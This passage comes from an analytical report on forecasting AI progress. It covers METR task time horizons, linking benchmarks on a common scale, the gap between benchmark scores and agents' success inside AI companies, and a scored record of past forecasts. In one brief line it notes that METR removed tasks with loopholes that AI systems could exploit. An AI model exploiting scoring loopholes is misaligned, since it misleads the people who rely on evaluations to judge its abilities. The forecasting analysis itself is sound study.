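New tests have a similar problem, because when nearly every system fails a test, the scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve and give little information about how hard the test is. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were far beyond existing systems, but said they had probably overestimated the difficulty for this reason. The Tier 4 results ten months later fit that warning, though faster progress probably contributed too.

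### Joining an old test to a new one

Since one test covers only a narrow range, measuring a long trend requires putting several tests on a common scale. Exam designers do this with **item response theory**, a set of methods that estimate the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question (or item) at the same time. Epoch AI uses a simplified version that treats a whole benchmark as one item, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

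Suppose a system scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and that the logits of both scores rise equally fast with capability. The logits are 2.2 and −1.4, so the new test is harder by 3.6 logits. A later system that scores 70% on the new test has a logit of 0.8 there, which corresponds to a logit of 4.4 and a score of 98.8% on the old test. This estimate doesn't require running the later system on the old test, where its score would be too close to the ceiling to measure its capability well.

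If the shared system's score on the old test should have been 95%, the link is wrong by 0.7 logits, and every comparison between early and late systems is off by the same amount. An ordinary measurement error affects only one test's results, but a linking error stays in the series permanently. If researchers replace the test every year and each link adds an independent error, the errors accumulate like the shocks of a random walk.

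In the running example with half its noise from measurement, the typical three-year error was 1.8 doublings. If linking one test to the next added an error of half a doubling in each of the three years ahead, that would rise to 2.0. Links are more precise when the tests have many systems in common, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

Using a single number for capability is another weakness. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. If most of the systems used to link two tests come from one company, the link will reflect that company's strengths. Scores from outside sources also come from different set-ups. Splitting one benchmark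 into two would double its weight in the results.

The common scale still works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's task time horizons, while the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

Linking benchmarks into one series is less reliable for detecting a change of pace. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually found the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered, so an apparent change of pace in a linked series needs support from other evidence.

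### The link between METR's two sets of tasks

METR has already replaced its own test once, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that AI systems could exploit.

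Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how well the two versions match, using the seven systems with results on both. Costa fitted a line to the logarithm of each system's new task time horizon against the logarithm of its old one. The slope would be 1 if the change of tasks had multiplied every result by the same factor. It was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Leaving out any one system gave slopes between 1.13 and 1.28.

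This agrees with METR's own figures, in which the new tasks made the trend since 2024 steeper by a factor of 1.22, but the agreement isn't independent confirmation because both numbers come from the same results. At a pace of 3.3 doublings a year, Costa's interval corresponds to a difference of 0.2 to 3.9 doublings after three years.

Costa's line treats the old results as exact, although they contain errors. Random errors in the old results flatten a fitted slope, and errors common to both versions pull it towards 1. Neither kind of error can explain a slope above 1, so Costa's slope is either real or due to chance in a sample of seven.

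Seven systems are too few for a precise answer. Costa calculated that the comparison could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Detecting a distortion of 10% would take about 31 shared systems, if they were as noisy and as spread out as these seven. The same comparison between MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro would take 23. At 3.3 doublings a year, a 10% distortion adds up to a full doubling in three years.

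Another problem is that the choice of scale determines whether MMLU-Pro appears to spread systems further apart than MMLU. For six systems with scores on both tests, the slope was 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 on the percentage scale and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. The logit scale suits percentage scores better than the other two, but Costa points out that it is not the only correct choice, and that MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in content as well as difficulty.

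Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from training compute but gave up because too few systems had both a public compute estimate and a METR result. Of the 62 systems in the sample, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a METR result, but only seven had both. Companies that keep their models private had published no usable compute figure for any of their 2026 releases in the sample, and METR had no results for any of the 35 models that anyone can download.

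METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record. Those results share tasks and methods, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 results from separate testers. Costa selected the sample, and the shares would differ in a full census.

### What a doubling of task length means

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They built two models in which difficulty follows a flexible curve as human time increases, fitted them to about four-fifths of the task families (groups of related tasks) and predicted results on the rest. They repeated the fitting and prediction until every family had been used as a test. Both models predicted better than METR's approach on all 12 measures.

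Over most of the range, tasks became steadily harder for AI systems as the time humans needed increased, but difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a task time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equally large on METR's graph. The estimates changed most for six systems with task time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

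This distorts the trend line less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's overall ability without converting it to minutes, the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's published results. METR's estimates use a system's results on every task, which smooths over the flat stretch. METR's graph is thus a good record of ability on these tasks, but its values in minutes are less exact.

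A forecast about one-month tasks depends on the conversion to hours at lengths where nobody has data, since the longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the same relationship should hold for longer tasks, and METR's usual model would not detect it if the relationship became flatter or steeper.

Going from 30 hours to 167 takes 2.5 doublings, or 9 months at the current pace. It would take 13 months if each of those doublings required 1.5 times as much improvement as before, and 4.5 months if each required half as much.

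Longer tasks also take more skilled work to measure. Timing three people on each of 40 week-long tasks would take 4,800 hours. Even in the current set, 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America describes their human times as estimates. If the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, the growth rate will be wrong.

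Within the existing range, the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the error bars on individual systems by 14%.

The statistical method can also change the results, even when the AI systems stay the same. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting program mistakenly included a penalty term, which pulls estimates away from the values that best match the data (METR, 2026).

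Outside software, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite work at METR that found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study that found the same across many kinds of paid work. A forecast in hours of software work may not translate into hours of other work.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

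The largest published gap between benchmarks and real work comes from the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). The paper converted scores on the Epoch index into task time horizons at 80% success and compared them with the length of task that AI agents complete at that rate inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* were higher, at 111 and 114 respectively.

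For the best system on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

For a forecaster, whether the gap is growing matters more than how large it is. A constant 33-fold gap is 5 doublings, so at the current pace performance on real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months. If the gap widens every year, the benchmark trend overstates how fast performance on real work improves, and the error grows with the forecast horizon.

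OpenAI's figures come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates on work that researchers delegated and agents finished without help. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from those rates, made by placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and joining the two points with METR's S-curve.

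| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% estimate for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. But the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. At 80% success it barely changed, so a forecast of no change made in March would have been nearly right.

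The two rates differ because success declined more gradually with task length in October. When agents improve mostly on long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% point hardly moves. METR (2026) warns that in its own data, better results on the hardest tasks can even lower the 80% estimate. Both 80% estimates in the table are also far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks used to estimate them.

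Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point, which METR's direct measurements partly support. The best public models reach up to 27 hours at 50% success. The length at 80% success has usually been four to six times shorter, so it should be about five to seven hours. Naam's converted figure of 26.7 hours is roughly four to six times that, so the conversion probably accounts for about two of the seven doublings in the 133-fold gap. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

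Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published comparable data. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. But "led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

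The third objection is that researchers may sometimes delegate work that nobody could complete as described, which would put the ceiling on success below 100%, as faulty questions do on a test. If one delegated task in five were impossible, agents would have completed 57% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks in October and 44% of the possible four-to-eight-hour ones, and the 80% length would rise from 16 to about 44 minutes. That would narrow the gap by a little over one doubling, so it can't be the whole explanation.

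Evidence from outside these companies also suggests the gap is real. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR staff reviewed some of its submissions by hand, none was good enough to merge unchanged. Automatically scored benchmarks count some unfinished work as success.

Success also depends on the kind of work and on how much people help. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.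 However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The same agents could therefore handle tasks of a few days with supervision but only about two hours without it.

If agents' time horizon starts at 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, they would complete half of one-month tasks at OpenAI without help in about two and a half years. With METR's figures, a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, they would do so in nine or ten months.

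The slower forecast has a weakness, because it rests on two dates seven months apart and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between them. Researchers may have learned which jobs to delegate, which would make the agents look better than they are. They may also have begun to delegate harder jobs of the same length, which would make the agents look worse.

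## How extrapolations of AI trends have fared

Several forecasts of AI benchmark results can now be checked. Most were made about a year ahead, and the METR trend can be checked over only 20 months. Evidence about forecasts over longer horizons has to come from hindcasts.

The no-change forecast, which assumes that the latest result will repeat, is a harder reference to beat than the average of all earlier results. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared the two in hindcasts that used only results from earlier years or months. The no-change forecast's average error was about a third lower for yearly forecasts and a fifth lower for monthly ones.

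### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on several AI tests each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of hard high-school competition problems on which the best system then scored 7%. For June 2022 the forecasters predicted about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. A Google model scored 50.3%, close to the roughly 52% they had predicted for June 2025.

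On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the forecasters predicted 57% and the best system reached 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of their forecasts. They did better on the other two tests, which covered images altered to fool a classifier and actions in short videos, though those results were also somewhat in the tails.

The MATH forecast had little skill. It missed by 37 percentage points and the no-change forecast missed by 43, which gives a skill of 0.26, or 0.46 on the logit scale. But the forecast was a human judgement rather than a trend extrapolation, as MATH was only months old and there was almost no trend to extend. Experts did no better, and Steinhardt includes himself among those who underestimated progress in *AI forecasting two years in*. He had found the 52% forecast for 2025 surprisingly high. He did notably better with his own forecasts for mid-2023, which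 he registered in July 2022 with recent results to work from.

### Hindcasts from training compute

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI made hindcasts based on training compute. Owen used the scores of smaller language models to predict those of larger ones, across eleven families of models and a 100,000-fold range of compute. When the larger model had ten times the compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. The average error on individual tasks was 18 points, larger because errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an overall score.

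If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. But predicting performance at a given date would be harder than Owen's hindcasts suggest, because the forecaster would also have to predict the growth in compute and any gains from better algorithms at the same compute.

### METR's trend after March 2025

In March 2025 the best AI system had a task time horizon of about one hour. Over the 20 months to November 2026, METR's seven-month doubling time implied 2.9 doublings, to about 7 hours. A four-month doubling time, which fitted the faster progress of 2024, implied five doublings, to 32 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

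The seven-month forecast was therefore 1.9 doublings too low. Its line reaches 27 hours in December 2027, about 13 months late. The four-month forecast was 0.2 doublings too high. The no-change forecast of one hour was 4.8 doublings too low, so even the seven-month forecast had a skill of 0.84.

METR's interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days. Even a doubling time of 166 days gives only 13 hours, less than half the reported 27, because the rise from one hour to 27 took a doubling about every 128 days. The miss looks ordinary under the random walk formula, which gives a typical error of 1.5 doublings 20 months ahead, with six years of data and a yearly noise of 1 doubling.

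The starting point also mattered, because o3's time horizon of 110 minutes was above METR's trend line. Extending the seven-month doubling time from o3 instead of from the one-hour level gives 12 hours, which is 1.2 doublings too low. Later systems did not fall back to the old line, so forecasters who assumed o3's lead would last did better.

### How solid the 27-hour figure is

METR used a different set of tasks for the 27-hour estimate than for the one-hour estimate in 2025. In May 2026 it added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. For the November update it added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

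The new tasks may give lower values than METR's earlier tasks for the same system. Extrapolating back from 27 hours at the current doubling time of 3.6 months puts the best system's time horizon at 2.7 hours in November 2025 and 4.3 hours in February 2026. On the earlier tasks, the leading systems at those dates had time horizons of 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) and about 12 hours (Opus 4.6), which are higher by about 1 and 1.5 doublings.

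Some of this gap may be luck, since record scores tend to be lucky and the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the whole gap comes from the change of tasks, 27 hours on the new scale corresponds to about 54 to 75 hours on the old one. The seven-month forecast would then be 2.9 to 3.4 doublings too low.

A different statistical model could instead lower the figure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves reduce the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would bring 27 hours down to 18 and the miss down to 1.3 doublings. The usual error bars of a factor of two make the size of the miss uncertain by a doubling or more, but its direction is fairly certain, because even half of 27 hours is well above 7.

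The result also covers only work that a computer can grade. AI systems usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks of this kind. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that AI systems fell short on the open-ended ones.

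### Forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast for the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, Cotra set the median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Cotra revised the forecast seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

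Then METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and reliably solved four of them. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that their time horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it. Growing from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months.

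The November figure of 27 hours was close to the median of Cotra's January forecast. Six more weeks at the current pace would bring it to about 35 hours, which is inside the January range and 1.5 doublings short of 100 hours. On this reading, Cotra's March revision moved the forecast by two doublings in response to a single noisy result. But if the new tasks do give values 1 to 1.5 doublings lower than the old ones, the year would end at 70 to 100 hours on the old scale, and the March revision would be the better forecast. Cotra had foreseen this problem, doubting that METR could find enough comparable tasks to measure the best systems through December.

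METR staff had made similar guesses in late 2025, when the record was 2 hours 42 minutes. In an informal poll of about a dozen people, the average probability was 68% for passing 16 hours by the end of 2026 and 29% for passing 32 hours, which implies a median a little above 20 hours.

Purely mechanical forecasts from the same period depended on how much old data they used. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three spans of data. Applying each to Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours gives these forecasts for November 2026:

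| Data used | Doubling time (days) | Forecast (hours) | Miss against 27 hours (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 19 | 0.5 too low |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 36 | 0.4 too high |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 90 | 1.7 too high |

The shortest span gave the least accurate forecast, though it would give the most accurate one if the outcome is near 75 hours on the old scale. One year ahead, the choice of span changed the forecast by 2.2 doublings, which is larger than the error of any of the three forecasts.

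Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' compute. Growth had not slowed by November, but it could still do so in 2027.

### A forecast of levelling off

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues published in February 2026 can now be checked against new data. Its turning point, where an S-curve reaches half its ceiling, was 6 June 2025. The leading systems in METR's measurements around that date were o3, with a time horizon of 94 minutes in METR's later estimate, and xAI's Grok 4, at 109 minutes. The curve passes close to both, so its ceiling must be roughly three and a half hours.

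The paper's data stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025 with a task time horizon of about 2.9 hours. When the paper came out, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above the S-curve's ceiling, but its interval extended below the ceiling. The interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours, so all of it was above the ceiling. By November 2026 the S-curve was 3 doublings too low. A no-change forecast from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been 3.2 doublings too low, so the S-curve's skill relative to that forecast was only about 0.1.

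The S-curve had fitted the earlier data far more closely than METR's exponential, but the exponential forecast better. Ge and colleagues had warned that they evaluated each curve on the same data they had used to fit it, which they considered unavoidable with 15 systems.

They also proposed a second model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

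$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big[1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big]$$

Here *h* is the task time horizon, *b* is the base ability and *r* is the quality of the reasoning, which counts only for reasoning models. Both *b* and *r* follow S-curves in the release date *t*, and the γs set their weights. In the fit to METR's data, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

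The model's forecasts were already too low before that date. METR's trend, with a seven-month doubling time, gives a time horizon of about 5 hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. METR also saw no levelling off between July and November.

The mathematics of the model explains why it tends to forecast a slowdown. Ge and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which capability is a product of *k* S-curves, each starting a fixed interval α after the last. The growth rate of the logarithm of capability is then

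$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[1-\sigma(t-i\alpha)\big]$$

Each term starts near 1 and falls to 0 as its technology matures, so the sum can only decrease. Growth looks exponential for a while because several technologies are still improving, then slows as they mature one by one. In this version growth can never speed up, but Epoch AI found that the growth of real AI systems sped up in 2024. The fitted model allows one burst of faster growth, when reasoning arrives.

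Ge and colleagues forecast a plateau only if no new breakthrough came. Companies may have made one in 2026, for example in pretraining, in which case that condition was not met. But Ge and colleagues' model cannot predict when breakthroughs will arrive, and they leave that question to experts in the field.

### Forecasts that were too high

Not everyone underestimated progress. Before the middle of 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a task time horizon of 8 hours by August, though this was not a central forecast. GPT-5, the leading system that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings less.

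The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress at first than occurred. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that matching the scenario required a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. The best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared.

That forecast had some skill in percentage points but none on the logit scale. Its error was 10 percentage points, against 11 for the no-change forecast, a skill of 0.17. On the logit scale its error was 0.64, against 0.52 for the no-change forecast, a skill of −0.48. Actual progress on the logit scale was less than half of what the scenario required, and a trend forecast does worse than a no-change forecast whenever progress falls below half of the predicted amount.

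Another commenter pointed to the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve, which reached a time horizon of 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was about one hour in February 2026, 1.9 doublings short. However, Lifland and colleagues estimated that by November 2026 AI was speeding up research more than in the scenario.

### The published forecasts in order of forecast horizon

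The table lists the dated forecasts. The results in hours are METR's November 2026 figure unless another date appears.

| Forecast horizon | Made | Method | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | 75% |
| 9 months | April 2025 | *AI 2027*, faster-than-exponential curve | 4 hours at 80% success | About 1 hour (February 2026) |
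| 9 months | February 2026 | S-curve (Ge and colleagues) | About 3.5 hours | 27 hours |
| 10 months | August 2021 | Judgement of Hypermind forecasters | 13% on MATH | 50% |
| 10 months | August 2021 | Judgement of Hypermind forecasters | 57% on MMLU | 68% |
| 10 months | March 2026 | Cotra's judgement after Opus 4.6 | Over 100 hours | 27 hours |
| 11 months | January 2026 | Cotra's adjustment of the long-run trend | 24 hours (15–40) | 27 hours |
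| About a year | Late 2025 | Poll of METR staff | A little over 20 hours | 27 hours |
| 20 months | March 2025 | Seven-month doubling | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| 20 months | March 2025 | Four-month doubling | 32 hours | 27 hours |

The misses in the table do not grow steadily with forecast horizon. One of the two longest-horizon forecasts was among the closest, and some of the largest misses came within ten months. At these horizons, the assumed growth rate affected accuracy more than a few extra months did.

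### Longer hindcasts from METR's data

METR's measurements go back to GPT-2 in February 2019, so a forecaster can extend a line through GPT-2 and a later system to November 2026. GPT-2 had a task time horizon of 2 seconds, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had one of 5.4 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. That is 7.3 doublings in 4.1 years, or 1.8 a year. At that rate, the time horizon would reach 9 hours in November 2026. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes on METR's second set of tasks, which lowers the forecast to 4 hours.

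The table repeats the exercise for five systems. Where METR has two estimates for a system, the forecast from the older tasks comes first. The last column is the typical error from the random walk formula, assuming a yearly noise of 1 doubling and using the time between the two systems as the length of the data.

| Line through GPT-2 and | Forecast horizon (years) | Forecast for November 2026 | Too low by (doublings) | Typical error (doublings) |
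|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1.7 | 8 or 9 hours | 1.8 or 1.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, updated version (November 2023) | 3.0 | 5 or 1.2 hours | 2.4 or 4.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.7 | 9 or 4 hours | 1.6 or 2.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.7 | 49 minutes | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 6.5 | 5 hours | 2.4 | 6.3 |

The no-change forecast misses by far more than extrapolation in every case, even when the extrapolation uses only two data points and has a forecast horizon of several years. Starting from GPT-3.5, whose task time horizon was 36 seconds, the no-change forecast misses by 11.4 doublings, so the worst line in the table still has a skill of 0.80.

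Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because METR measured the old systems in 2025. The lines also depend heavily on GPT-2's value, which is uncertain. If that value is 3 seconds instead of 2, the GPT-4 line gives 6 hours, and if it is half a second, the line gives 32 hours. METR's own trend uses many systems, so it depends much less on that value.

GPT-4's value is doubtful too. It lies between 2 and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in this range are barely harder for AI systems. A small change in success rates therefore greatly changes the estimate. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. That change alone moved the hindcast by two doublings.

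### Whether the misses grow with the forecast horizon

Across the five lines, the miss does not rise steadily with the forecast horizon. The longest forecast, made from two systems released only 15 months apart, did better than two of the shorter ones. This must be partly luck, because the formula gives it a typical error of 6.3 doublings. But taken together, the misses are about as large as the formula predicts for a yearly noise of 1 to 1.3 doublings.

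The next table shows how the errors in a single forecast grew. The forecast extends the line through GPT-2 and GPT-4. All the results except the last use METR's first set of tasks.

| Result | Years after GPT-4 | Line | METR's measurement | Miss (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 62 minutes | 56 minutes | 0.1 too high |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.8 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.4 too low |
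| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours | 0.9 too low |
| Best system, November 2026 | 3.7 | 9 hours | 27 hours | 1.6 too low |

The extrapolated line was almost exactly right nearly two years ahead, but after that it fell behind the actual results by about one doubling a year. A good record at one horizon therefore did not guarantee a good forecast a year further out. A lasting rise in the growth rate produces this pattern, but so could random shocks that happened to run in the same direction.

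Whether forecasts were too low or too high depended on their method. Forecasts that extended the long-run average pace were too low, as were those from the S-curve and the 2021 contest. Forecasts that assumed a sharp acceleration in 2025 were too high, as was the forecast Cotra revised after the jump to Opus 4.6, when measured on the new scale. The record doesn't support always adjusting forecasts in the same direction, since a forecaster who had learned from the 2021 contest to expect faster progress would have done badly by relying on *AI 2027* in the summer of 2025.

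There are also far fewer independent cases than forecasts. All five hindcasts, and every forecast in hours for late 2026, depend on the same 27-hour figure, so an error of one doubling in that figure would put them all off by the same factor. The MATH and MMLU forecasts came from one group on one date, and both were too low because language models improved generally. The whole record reflects perhaps three separate events: the jump in language models in 2022, the smaller-than-hoped gains of early 2025, and the faster growth that followed.

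Older forecasting contests provide less evidence than their size suggests. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned AI forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) counted 111 questions, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The questions with the longest horizons could not yet have been among those 69.

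It is also too early to check METR's forecast for one-month tasks. At the current pace, AI systems would be able to complete tasks that long around September 2027, almost two years before METR's central date.
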